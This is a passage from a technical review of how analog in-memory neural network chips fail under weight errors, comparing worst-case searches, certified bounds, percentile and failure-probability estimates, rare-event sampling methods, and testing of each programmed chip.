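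In 2023, Yan and colleagues reported that 65% of the weight errors in this network were either zero or at the bound. The search changed weights in the convolutional layers and the final layer more often than in the layers between. The convolutional layers apply the same weights across an image, so a single error there affects many calculations.

A simple approximation shows why so many errors end up at the bound. For small errors, the change in one image's margin is roughly

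g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where eᵢ is the error in weight i and gᵢ is the slope of the margin with respect to that weight. To lower this sum as far as possible, each error has to be as large as the bound allows and have the opposite sign to its slope. The margin then falls by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Weights with no influence on the margin can stay as they are.

If all n slopes have the same magnitude g, the worst pattern lowers the margin by nεg. With independent errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the typical change is εg√(n/3), because their effects mostly cancel. The worst pattern therefore changes the margin √(3n) times as much as a typical one, which is about 420 times for a network with 60,000 weights and 5,700 times for one with 11 million. Real slopes are unequal and change as the errors grow, but the calculation shows how a network can tolerate random errors well and still be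 very sensitive to coordinated ones.

### The missing mean and the size of 0.03

For the random draws, the table gives only the lowest accuracy, not the mean, so it does not show that a stable mean can hide a severe failure, though it is often read that way. In their introduction, Yan and colleagues cite another study in which write-verify kept the average loss of accuracy below 0.5%, but they do not report averages for these six networks. They also do not report percentiles or specify how errors were distributed within the bound.

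Three of the networks failed seriously under random draws alone. The lowest accuracy was 25 points below the error-free value for ConvNet, 26 points for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and 40 points for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet draw that scored 25.33% was a rare failure hidden by the mean if that mean was about 64%, but if it was about 40%, designers would have seen the problem without a search. The case for a hidden failure is stronger for LeNet, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16. Their worst draws were within 7 points of the error-free accuracy, so their means must have been at least that close.

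The bound of 0.03 may also be less strict than it sounds, because it is a fraction of the largest weight that the devices can represent, and most weights in a trained network are much smaller. If the largest weight is 1 and a typical weight is 0.05, an error of 0.03 changes the typical weight by 60%. For an 8-bit weight on four 2-bit devices, a tolerance of 0.1 level per device allows an error of 0.1 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 8.5 steps out of 255, or 3.3%, the same percentage as for a 4-bit weight.

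Yan and colleagues also do not say whether they rescaled the weights so that the largest was 1 before adding errors of up to 0.03. If they did not, the errors were very large compared with the weights in some layers. A common rule sets the standard deviation of a layer's weights at the start of training to √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs per neuron. In the widest layers of ResNet-18, n is 4,608, which gives a standard deviation of 0.021, so an error of 0.03 would be larger than a typical starting weight.

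Tightening the bound helps, but only at values that would make programming very slow. Yan and colleagues repeated the search with smaller bounds. The largest bound at which accuracy fell by no more than 5% was 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was below 20% even with a bound of 0.001.

### Proving a lower limit

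A search can prove that a network is fragile but not that it is safe, because each pattern it finds only sets an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a better search may find a worse pattern. If a pattern reduces accuracy to 0%, the search has found the worst case, since accuracy cannot go any lower. But when the worst pattern found leaves LeNet at 97.31% with a bound of 0.009, the search may have missed a more damaging one.

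Certified bounds provide the missing lower limit on worst-case accuracy. For one image at a time, they can prove that no error pattern within the error bound changes the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. True worst-case accuracy cannot be lower than this share.

Weng and colleagues developed such a proof for weight errors. Calculating the exact minimum of the margin is too slow for large networks, so they calculate a value that the margin cannot fall below. They enclose the output of each neuron between two straight lines. For example, a ReLU neuron replaces negative values with zero. If weight errors can make its input y anything from −1 to 3, its output lies between the lines 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). They follow these lines through the remaining layers to find a score that the true class cannot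 fall below and a score that each rival cannot exceed. If the true class still has the highest score, none of the weight errors considered can cause the network to misclassify the image.

The method can fail to prove that a safe image is safe, for two reasons. First, the lines allow outputs that the neuron can never produce. At y = −1, for instance, the lower line gives −0.75, while the real output is 0. Second, the calculation combines the true class's lowest score with the rival's highest, even if no single error pattern could cause both.

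Tsai and colleagues derived a formula that limits how much errors in all layers at once can lower the margin. If each weight's error is at most ε, errors in the final layer can lower the margin by at most 2ε times the sum of that layer's inputs. With 100 inputs of 1 and an ε of 0.03, this is 2 × 0.03 × 100 = 6. The margin falls by this amount when every weight of the true class is 0.03 too low and every weight of the rival is 0.03 too high. Errors in earlier layers add terms that the formula multiplies by the size of the weights in later layers. The total grows quickly with depth, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is practical only for small errors.

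Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, give a more general condition. When ε limits each weight error separately, it takes the form

errors can change the answer only if margin ≤ 2Lε

L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that any class score can change per unit of the largest weight error. In the final-layer example, L is 100, and the condition gives the same limit of 6. An image with a margin of 2 would be safe for any bound below 2/(2 × 100) = 0.01. The condition applies to any type of network and to errors in several layers. But a proof requires L to be a guaranteed maximum, and Evans and Tanner only estimate it for the trained networks they test.

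Certified bounds for weight errors have improved but still cover only modest cases. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers on 100 images. They allowed errors in one layer at a time, up to a set percentage of the range between that layer's smallest and largest weights. With errors of up to 0.2% in one of the layers, they proved 69 images safe, compared with 13 for an older method. For weights between −1 and 1, a bound of 0.03 is 1.5% of the range, more than seven times as large, and on an analog in-memory chip it applies to all layers at once. Tumlin and colleagues report that wide layers and errors in several layers make their calculation much slower.

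In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) applied certified bounds to an analog circuit that stores its weights in digital registers and multiplies with transistor currents. They modeled manufacturing variation mainly through two transistor properties that affect all neurons together, and let each vary by one, two or three standard deviations.

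| Task | Accuracy without variation | Certified, 1 standard deviation | Certified, 2 | Certified, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, fully connected network | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

The calculation took seconds per image, while 1,000 circuit simulations of the convolutional network took almost a day. However, the networks are tiny, and one of the digit classifiers has only ten hidden neurons. The calculated limits contained only about 98% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs, so the guarantee holds for the simplified circuit model, not every simulated chip. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues expect the method to run on much larger networks, but they found that the variations' effect becomes too large for useful predictions.

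Proofs for separate images can also understate worst-case accuracy. Suppose each of 100 test images could be misclassified under a different error pattern, but no pattern could cause more than one misclassification. Certified accuracy would be 0%, while true worst-case accuracy would be 99%. None of these studies certifies the accuracy of the networks in the six-network comparison at a bound of 0.03. Robustness at the smaller bounds, where the search found little damage, also remains unproven.

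### Whether likelihood can be ignored

The worst error pattern clearly matters when an attacker can alter a chip's memory, because the attacker will pick the most damaging errors, however rarely they would arise by chance. But nobody chooses the programming errors of an analog in-memory chip, so the objection of El-Mhamdi and colleagues to worst-case limits applies here.

Taken literally, Yan and colleagues' argument would rule out a chip design because of an error pattern that might not occur once in the lifetime of the universe. It would also do little to help designers choose between networks, because ResNet-18 scores 0.00% on all three of its tasks at a bound of 0.03. A worst-case search is more informative when the result is good. If certified bounds could confirm a high worst-case accuracy, engineers would not need to know the error distribution.

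The research group has since moderated its position. In their March 2026 overview, Qin and colleagues restate the worst-case problem and describe the dangerous combinations of errors as "rare but plausible". But they also concede that the most extreme combinations "may be exceedingly rare" and are hard to use as a practical design goal, so they use the k-th percentile accuracy instead, usually with k = 1.

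## The case for percentiles and failure probabilities

Designers can estimate how many bad chips a factory is likely to produce and how poorly those chips will perform, instead of averaging over all chips or searching for the worst conceivable one. Yan and colleagues took this approach in 2023, in the paper that proposed k-th percentile accuracy for analog in-memory chips. They put the probability of the absolute worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and argued that designers can safely ignore it.

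The number of simulations needed depends on how rare the failures are. A few hundred runs are enough to set a limit that 99% of chips meet, but showing that failures are as rare as one in 100 million takes hundreds of millions of plain random draws.

### Estimating the k-th percentile accuracy

If A is the accuracy of a randomly drawn chip, the k-th percentile accuracy aₖ is the value at which

P(A ≤ aₖ) = k/100

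Yan and colleagues use k = 1 and 10,000 runs, so their estimate is the hundredth-lowest accuracy. They give it a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 percentage points.

This interval is much wider than the one for a mean. If accuracy varies between chips with a standard deviation of 2 points, 10,000 runs estimate the mean to within about 0.04 points. A percentile is harder to estimate because it depends only on the results near it. On average, 100 of the 10,000 runs fall below the true 1st percentile, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the true percentile probably lies between the 80th-lowest and 120th-lowest results. These can be far apart when the tail is thin. Yan and colleagues give one interval for all their experiments, although it should vary with the network and the size of the errors. With 300 runs, the estimate is the third-lowest result, and the interval grows to roughly ±5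 points.

Qin and colleagues call the percentile "stable and actionable". It is stable in that more runs bring the estimate closer to a fixed value. But Yan and colleagues go too far when they write that it guarantees a lower bound on performance, because 1% of chips fall below it, which would be 10,000 cars in a fleet of a million with one chip each. Their choice of k = 1 is also hard to reconcile with their view that even an extremely improbable failure is unacceptable in a car or an aircraft. A smaller k would be stricter but require more runs. For k = 0.0001, or one chip in a million, using the hundredth-lowest result as the estimate would take 100 million runs.

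### A limit from 299 runs

A designer who wants only a cautious lower limit needs far fewer runs. Each run has a 99% chance of landing above the 1st percentile, so the chance that all n runs do so is 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299 this is 4.95%, so the lowest of 299 results lies below the 1st percentile with 95% confidence. If that lowest result is 92%, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of chips reach 92%.

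The argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the runs are independent and the error model is right. The usual 300 or so runs are just enough, but a paper that reports only the mean and standard deviation omits the one number needed to apply the argument.

*Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear engineers use the same reasoning. Their standard is the largest of 59 results, known as the Wilks limit. Because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%, the largest error in 59 runs exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Engineers can also take the second-largest of 93 results, which depends less on a single unlucky run. For the 1st percentile of accuracy, the equivalent is the second-lowest of 473 results.

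Roy and colleagues applied the Wilks limit to simulated processors that compute with light. Each processor has 32 physical properties, such as the alignment of its parts, that can be slightly off. One task was to predict the pressure in a heat exchanger. For each of five networks trained without variation in these properties, the largest average pressure error among 59 random devices was between 4.51% and 4.92%, so all five passed a test with a 5% threshold. But between 0.1% and 0.8% of 1,000 random devices exceeded 5%. The test allows this because it sets no limit on the errors of the worst 5% of devices.

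In eleven other networks, none of the 1,000 random devices had an average pressure error above 1%, but a search within the same tolerances found one that did. Such devices may still be very rare, as the random tests suggested.

### Why the lowest accuracy is a poor measure

The lowest result is useful as a limit on a percentile, but some researchers report it by itself as a measure of robustness. In *Fully analogue in-memory neural computing via quantum tunneling effect*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a network that uses tunnel diodes for its nonlinear steps instead of digital circuits. They multiplied each stored coefficient by a random factor, usually close to 1, and measured accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times at each noise level and reported the lowest accuracy as their main result.

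Li and colleagues call the lowest accuracy across their runs the worst-case accuracy, but their errors are Gaussian and have no largest value, so another run may always produce a worse pattern. Adding runs can lower this result but never raise it. The lowest accuracy is a rough estimate of the 1st percentile with 100 runs and of the 0.01th percentile with 10,000, so readers cannot compare it between studies with different numbers of runs. Li and colleagues found that larger networks lost less accuracy, and this comparison is fairer because they used the same number of runs for every network.

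The lowest result can also seem to have settled when it is still falling. If accuracies follow a Gaussian curve, the lowest of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a million about 4.9. A thousand times as many runs lower it by less than two standard deviations, so a graph of the lowest result soon looks almost flat. Roy and colleagues found that the largest error in their tests grew little between 64 and 1,000 random devices.

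Rare failures also make the lowest simulated accuracy erratic. In the earlier example, ordinary chips average 95%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and one chip in 10,000 drops to 10%. If two laboratories each simulated 10,000 of these chips, almost half the time one would report a lowest accuracy of about 93% and the other 10%.

### What a percentile hides

A percentile shows where the worst chips begin but not how bad they are. Suppose two designs both have a 1st percentile accuracy of 90%, but the worst 1% of chips score between 89% and 90% in design A and anywhere between 10% and 90% in design B. Design A would be much safer in a vehicle, even though the percentile is the same.

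Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, closes this gap. It is the average accuracy of the worst k% of chips:

CVaRₖ = average of A over chips with A ≤ aₖ

To estimate average accuracy in the worst 1% of cases from 10,000 runs, an analyst averages the hundred lowest results. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (Jonsson and Lelong, 2021) calls the same quantity expected shortfall and calculates it for circuits together with percentiles and failure probabilities.

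Failure probability starts from the other end, with a floor that the designer sets in advance. If accuracies in the worst 1% are spread evenly over the ranges above, the two designs compare as follows:

| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 89.5% | 50% |
| Probability of accuracy below 80% | 0 | 0.875% |

For very rare failures, a percentile can be even less sensitive than the mean. In the example with one failed chip in 10,000, the mean falls by 0.0085 points but the 1st percentile falls by only about 0.002, because the failed chips only shift the cutoff to a slightly worse ordinary chip. The conditional value at risk of the worst 1% falls from 93.7% to 92.8%, about a hundred times the change in the mean. Even this drop could be mistaken for ordinary variation between designs, and an analyst who sampled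 only a few hundred chips would probably not see it.

Failure probability suits safety engineering best because it separates how often chips fail from how well the others work. However, it treats a chip just below the accuracy floor the same as one that is always wrong, and the choice of floor is a matter of judgment. A designer can reduce both problems by reporting failure probabilities for several floors, such as 90%, 80% and 50%.

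### The cost of plain sampling

Suppose an analyst simulates n chips and none falls below the floor. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure probability is then no higher than 3/n. For 1,000 runs the bound is 0.3%, and for 100,000 runs it is 0.003%. Roy and colleagues report slightly higher bounds of 0.37% and 0.0037% for the same numbers of runs. Their interval is two-sided and leaves only a 2.5% chance that the true value is higher.

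We can apply this rule to the 100,000 random draws in Yan and colleagues (2022), where the lowest accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 88.77%. With 95% confidence, no more than 0.003% of chips with errors from the same distribution would score lower. Among a million cars, up to about 30 could still have such a chip. The draws don't show whether those chips would score 88% or zero.

The acceptable failure probability depends on how many chips are in use. Memory manufacturers routinely calculate it. In Jonsson and Lelong's example, a manufacturer plans to make a million memory chips with a million cells each and accepts 100 defective cells in total. Each cell can then fail with a probability of at most 100/10¹², or 10⁻¹⁰. A carmaker that puts one neural network chip in each of a million cars, and wants at most a 1% chance that any chip falls below the floor, needs a failure probability of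 about one in 100 million per chip.

By the 3/n rule, that takes 300 million runs without a failure. In Yan and colleagues' 2022 comparison, each run took 2.31 minutes for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and about half a second for LeNet. At these speeds, the computing time on one processor would be:

| Bound on failure probability | Runs without a failure | LeNet | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
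| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 minutes | 12 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4.5 hours | 48 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 19 days | 13 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5 years | 1,300 years |

The runs are independent, so a thousand processors could do the last calculation for ResNet-18 in about 16 months, and newer processors would be faster. An analyst looking only for severe failures could also save time by first testing each error pattern on a few hundred images, which is enough to tell an accuracy of 70% from one of 10%. Plain sampling may therefore be feasible for small networks, but every tenfold reduction in the bound still takes ten times as many runs.

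Estimating the failure probability takes more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(number of failures observed), so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the failure probability is one in 100 million, observing that many takes about 10 billion runs.

A common shortcut is to fit a curve to the worst results and extend it further into the tail. Roy and colleagues tried this with 100,000 random devices for each of four tasks, using the generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves designed for tails. For two tasks, the largest error the fitted curve allowed was smaller than the error of a device that a search had already found within the tolerances, which would mean that this device could not exist. They concluded that such extrapolation was unreliable and used the observed counts instead.

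### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The analyst draws error patterns from an altered distribution and gives each one a weight:

weight = probability density under the real distribution / density under the altered distribution

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the number of all runs.

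A simple case shows how much this can save. Suppose a single combination of the weight errors decides whether a network fails. Call it z and scale it so that it follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network fails when z exceeds 5.61, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. The analyst now shifts the distribution so that z has a mean of 5.61, and half of the runs fail. The weight of a run is

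exp(5.61²/2 − 5.61z)

A run at z = 5.61 has a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and one at z = 6 about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Averaging the weights over all runs, with zeros for runs that do not fail, gives the correct failure probability of about 10⁻⁸. About 640 runs reduce the standard error to 10%, compared with 10 billion runs for plain sampling. At 2.31 minutes per run, that takes about one day instead of 44,000 years.

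In practice, the analyst does not know where to shift the distribution. Jonsson and Lelong choose the shift automatically:

1. They draw a first set of random variations and simulate the circuit with each one.
2. They calculate the shift that would have made the estimate vary least. For Gaussian errors, this problem has a single best solution, which Newton's method, a standard numerical technique, can find.
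3. They draw a new set around the shifted mean and calculate the weighted average.

The first set must contain some failures to show where to shift, so Jonsson and Lelong extend the method for very rare events. They report that it can estimate probabilities around 10⁻¹⁰ in circuits with a few tens to several thousand random variables. Calculations that would take millions or billions of plain runs may then need only hundreds or thousands.

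Neural networks are a harder case, partly because failures may lie in several directions. Suppose the network in the example also fails when a second, independent combination of errors exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. The 640 shifted runs would almost certainly contain no such failure. The analyst would report a failure probability of one in 100 million, with a small standard error, when the true value is about 100 times higher. Memory designers have used mixtures of several shifted distributions, which can cover several failure regions only if all of those regions have been found.

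A large number of devices causes a different problem if the analyst does not know which direction to shift the errors in and makes every error larger instead. If the simulation increases the standard deviation of 1,000 independent errors by 10%, the average squared weight of a run rises from 1, its value in plain sampling, to about 4 million, and a handful of runs then determine the estimate. For a small network with 60,000 weights of its own, the average has nearly 400 digits. A shift along one known direction avoids this problem and works as well with a million devices as with ten, because the errors in all other directions keep their real distribution.

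Jonsson and Lelong warn that a badly chosen sampling distribution can make the estimate less precise than plain sampling. They also note that circuits usually respond to variations in a mildly nonlinear way, which makes a good shift of the distribution easier to find. Nobody has shown that the accuracy of a large network on an analog in-memory chip responds to variations this way.

### Importance sampling for digital faults

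Researchers have applied importance sampling to neural networks on digital chips, where a typical fault is a single flipped bit. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a network's average accuracy after one such fault. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, has about 3.5 billion places where a bit can flip, and testing each for one second would take 111 years. Some of these faults are orders of magnitude more likely than others, because some values stay in the chip's registers much longer.

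Tyagi and colleagues therefore drew the likely faults more often and weighted the results to correct for this. They checked the method on two small networks for which they could test every fault. For three larger networks, they treated a random set of 500,000 faults as the complete list. Their estimates converged on the true average, but uniform sampling did not converge within several thousand draws. For the larger networks, uniform sampling gave average accuracies well above 100%, because the few high-probability faults dominated the calculation.

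However, Tyagi and colleagues were estimating mean accuracy. The ideal sampling distribution for that draws each fault in proportion to its probability times the accuracy that remains after it. Harmful faults are therefore drawn less often than equally probable harmless ones, but estimating the tail requires drawing harmful faults more often.

Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023), in *ISimDL*, did look for harmful faults, using gradients to calculate how strongly a network depends on each neuron and each bit, then drawing the influential ones more often. They tested two image classifiers on photographs of objects and traffic signs. The share of faults that lowered accuracy by a set amount was up to 15 times as high as with uniform sampling, and it reached about 59% within 100 draws. On one of the classifiers, VGG-11, favoring the bits with the highest place value worked better than the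 gradient method. Colucci and colleagues measured how efficiently the method finds damaging faults but did not weight those faults by their real probability, so their results do not give a failure probability.

These methods do not transfer easily to analog weights. An analyst can list the possible bit flips and score each one separately, but analog errors change nearly every weight at once, and the damage depends on the combination. No published study seems to use importance sampling to estimate how often analog weight errors cause a network to fail. Roy and colleagues mention the technique as an established tool of circuit design but calculated their own bounds from uniform draws.

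### Splitting a rare failure into levels

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If a chip has to pass through eight levels of decreasing accuracy to reach the floor, and one chip in ten at each level reaches the next, the failure probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 error patterns and keep the 100 with the lowest accuracy. The highest accuracy among these becomes the first level.
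2. Make small random changes to the surviving patterns, and accept a change only if accuracy stays below the current level. Continue until there are 1,000 patterns again.
3. Keep the worst 100 of these, set the next level and repeat until the level reaches the floor.
4. Multiply the shares that survived at each level.

In the one-direction example, the levels would be at about z = 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20 and 5.61. The whole calculation takes about 7,300 runs, or 12 days for ResNet-18 at 2.31 minutes per run.

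The small changes have to preserve the real distribution of the errors. For Gaussian errors, the analyst can set

new error = 0.9 × old error + 0.436 × fresh random error

The squares of 0.9 and 0.436 add up to 1, so the standard deviation stays the same. Splitting works for any number of devices and uses no weights that could become too large, so it is more promising than importance sampling when nobody knows which device errors cause failures.

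It is less precise, though. The standard error would be about 27% of the estimate with 1,000 independent patterns at each of the eight levels, and it is larger in practice because each new pattern resembles the one before it.

Splitting also depends on accuracy declining gradually before a failure. If a few error patterns cause a sudden collapse while similar patterns work normally, selecting the worst chips at each level leads to ordinary chips that are slightly worse and misses the collapse. When there are several failure regions, splitting can also miss some of them, because the patterns it selects may all lead toward one region. An analyst could define the levels by class-score margins, which change more gradually than accuracy, but this would not guarantee finding every region.

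### The nearest failure point

Structural engineers often avoid most of the sampling. They express each random quantity in standard deviations from its expected value, then search for the failing combination closest to the expected one. If its distance is β and the boundary between working and failing is flat, the failure probability is

P(failure) = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −β. In the one-direction example, β is 5.61, and the formula gives the exact answer of about one in 100 million without any random draws. This search differs from the search for worst-case accuracy within an error bound, because it looks for the most probable pattern that fails instead of the most damaging one.

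Assuming a flat boundary is risky for a network with many weights. Suppose a network with 60,000 weights fails whenever the length of its error pattern (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) exceeds 245 standard deviations. The nearest failing pattern is then 245 standard deviations from zero error, so the flat-boundary formula gives a failure probability of roughly 10⁻¹³⁰⁰⁰. But a random pattern typically has a length of √60,000, or about 245 standard deviations, so about half of all chips fail.

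The example is extreme, but a similar problem can arise when many small errors each do a little harm and no direction of error matters much more than the others. An estimate based on the nearest failure point also covers only one failure region. If a thousand separate regions lie at the same distance, the true failure probability can be up to a thousand times higher than the estimate. Analysts can start importance sampling from that point, which corrects for a curved boundary near it but not for regions elsewhere.

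Failure probabilities this small are also very sensitive to the measured size of the device errors. If the real standard deviation is 10% higher than the model assumes, the limit of 5.61 assumed standard deviations equals 5.1 real ones, and the failure probability is about one in 6 million, 17 times as high as calculated. More simulated runs would not help detect the mistake, because every run uses the same assumed standard deviation.

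## The case for testing every programmed chip

An estimate of failure probability is only as accurate as the error model behind it. Once a chip is programmed, a manufacturer no longer needs the model, because the programming errors stay in place and engineers can measure the chip's accuracy directly by running test images through it. This test works whether the chip's error pattern is common or one in a billion.

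In 2022, Yan and colleagues searched for patterns of device errors and found some that 100,000 random draws had missed. They therefore wrote that safety-critical applications may require a test of every programmed chip and that random sampling may not be an option for quality control. They repeated the advice in 2023. Qin and colleagues call for more attention to the tail in their 2026 overview, but they don't mention testing each chip.

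If one chip in 10,000 fails, a manufacturer that tests every chip discards 100 of every million instead of putting them in cars. The failure probability then matters mainly because it affects production cost, so designers still want to know it before production starts. An error pattern that a search finds but that never occurs on a real chip adds nothing to that cost.

The manufacturer may not have to discard the chips that fail. Programming errors are partly random, so engineers can program a chip again and get a new error pattern. If the two patterns were independent and each had a 1% chance of making the chip fail, one chip in 10,000 would fail twice. The real figure would be higher because reprogramming doesn't remove errors from fabrication.

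### The number of test images

The number of images a test needs depends on how small a loss of accuracy it has to detect. The table shows the chance that a chip passes each of three tests on randomly chosen images.

| True accuracy of the chip | At least 11 of 20 correct | At least 17 of 20 correct | At least 3,778 of 4,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | almost 100% | 98.4% | 95% |
| 94% | almost 100% | 97.1% | 12% |
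| 60% | 76% | 1.6% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 0.00007% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Testing each chip on 20 images is enough to tell a working chip from one that guesses among ten classes. Suppose that 100 chips in a batch of a million have an accuracy of 10% and the rest have 95%. If a chip must classify at least 11 images correctly to pass, the expected number of bad chips that pass is 0.00007, and the expected number of good chips that fail is about 0.01. But most chips with an accuracy of 60% would also pass. Raising the pass mark to 17 would reject nearly all of those, along with 1.6% of the good chips.

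Detecting a small loss in accuracy takes far more images, because the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% accuracy and 4,000 images, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points, which is just small enough to detect a drop of one point fairly reliably. Detecting a drop of half a point would take about 16,000 images, more than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

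Engineers can test a chip with fewer images if they also run the error-free network on those images, since the two differ in accuracy only because of images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If 2% of images are of this kind, engineers can detect a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy with about 1,600 images as reliably as they could with 4,000 without the comparison.

Testing is also fast, because the chip runs at its normal speed. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden assume that a small analog classifier takes 0.09 to 0.165 milliseconds per image, so 4,000 images would take less than a second. Larger networks would take longer, and handling the chip adds time. But testing a million chips takes a million tests however rare the failures are, whereas plain simulation needs 300 million runs to show that failures are rarer than one in 100 million.

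### Stopping when the result is clear

A chip with an accuracy of 10% doesn't need 4,000 images to fail. Saha, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing of Compute-in-Memory Based CNNs Using Probabilistic Test Acceptance Limits*, therefore let the number of images depend on the chip. Their method, progressive random sampling, works as follows:

1. Run a randomly chosen test image that the chip has not yet seen, and record whether the answer is correct.
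2. Calculate the share of correct answers so far, p, and the interval p ± m√(p(1 − p)/t), where t is the number of images so far and m sets how cautious the test is.
3. After at least 100 images, pass the chip if the whole interval lies above the required accuracy, and fail it if the whole interval lies below.
4. Otherwise continue with another image. If the images run out, decide by the measured accuracy.

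Suppose the required accuracy is 86.71%, m is 2.5 and a chip classifies 91% of its images correctly. After 200 images, the interval's lower end is 85.9%, which is below the requirement, so the test continues. After 300 images, it is 86.9%, and the chip passes. A chip that classifies only 10% correctly fails at the first check, after 100 images.

Saha and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated chips for each of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG16 and MobileNet. For VGG16 with the settings in the example, the test used 1,313 images on average. It wrongly passed 0.3% of the chips and wrongly failed none.

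They also put the images in a fixed order so that accuracy could be estimated quickly. They chose the order by running the test images on 500 simulated chips, then used another 500 to measure how far off the early estimates could be. They compared both methods with an earlier one that predicts a chip's accuracy from its output scores on a few images and runs the full test set only if the prediction is too close to the limit. The table gives the average number of images tested per VGG16 chip when 0.3% of the decisions are wrong.

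| Required accuracy | Random order | Fixed order | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.71% | 1,313 | 973 | 4,258 |
| 81.71% | 856 | 407 | 1,861 |

At the lower limit, the random order is 2.2 times as fast as the earlier method, and the fixed order 4.6 times.

In some settings, the fixed order let no bad chips through, but with only 1,000 simulated chips, the true escape rate could still be about 0.3%. In a million chips, that rate would put 3,000 substandard chips on the road. Most would probably be only just below the limit, because in the example a chip can pass at 100 images only if it gets at least 94 right.

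An interval with m = 3 has a 99.7% chance of containing the true accuracy if the tester checks it once, but here the tester checks it after every image, so a chip near the limit has many chances to cross it by luck. The error margin for the fixed order comes from 500 mostly ordinary chips. A chip with a very unusual error pattern might fail on different images, so the random order is safer for finding tail failures.

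### A certificate for the answers a chip gives

An accuracy test treats all of a chip's answers alike. In RACE-AIMC, a method by Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, the device also checks whether to accept each answer. It has several analog chips that hold the same network, and it uses only the best one. If that chip's confidence on an input is low, the device sends the input to a digital processor.

Yousuf and Lueker-Boden tested the idea in simulation on CIFAR-10. They set aside 10,000 images that they had not used for training and split them into three sets, each with a single purpose:

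1. With 3,000 images, they compare each chip's class scores with those of the digital network. They then subtract the average difference for each class from the chip's later scores.
2. With 2,000 images, they set a confidence threshold for each chip. Confidence is the gap between the two highest class scores. They accept as many of the most confident answers as they can while keeping an upper bound on the error rate at or below 8%. They then choose the chip that accepts the most answers per unit of energy.
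3. With 5,000 images, they test the chosen chip once, without changing anything. The chip receives a certificate if the upper bound on its error rate among accepted answers is at most 10%.

The bound in the last step is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of answers. If a chip makes e errors in n accepted answers, the bound U is the error rate at which

P(at most e errors in n answers) = 5%

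When a chip makes no errors, this gives the 3/n rule. In the first of five runs, the chip answered 3,545 of the 5,000 images and got 203 of them wrong, an error rate of 5.73%. The upper bound on the error rate was 6.41%, so the chip passed easily.

The third set matters because a threshold may do well on the images used to choose it partly by luck. The stricter 8% target leaves a margin for that luck. When Yousuf and Lueker-Boden aimed for 10% instead, the chips answered 77% of test inputs, but only three of the five runs earned a certificate.

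The six simulated chips ranged from nearly clean to very poor. Read noise rose from 1 to 10 microsiemens, programming noise from 2 to 30 microsiemens, and the share of stuck devices from 0.02% to 0.5%. The conductance range was 100 microsiemens. Only the last two layers of the network, with about 527,000 weights, ran on the analog chips.

All five runs received a certificate. The bound averaged 7.83% and was 8.87% in the worst run. The chips handled about 71% of inputs, and the digital processor handled the rest. Overall accuracy was 81.40%, the same as for the digital network. Averaging the outputs of all six chips gave only 75.32%, because the poor chips lowered the accuracy. In the energy model, the selective system used 69% less energy than running all six chips.

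These results are weak evidence about tail failures, because the cleanest chip was selected every time and was almost as accurate as the digital network even without deferral. The trials with missing chips are more informative. With the three best chips unavailable, the system accepted only 6.47% of inputs, and one run in five failed to get a certificate. The system became nearly useless, but it mostly detected that the remaining chips were unreliable.

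A confidence threshold alone would not give this protection, because a chip can be most confident when it is wrong, as with the worst LeNet that Yan and colleagues found. RACE-AIMC measures errors among the confident answers on each chip, so such a chip would not get a certificate.

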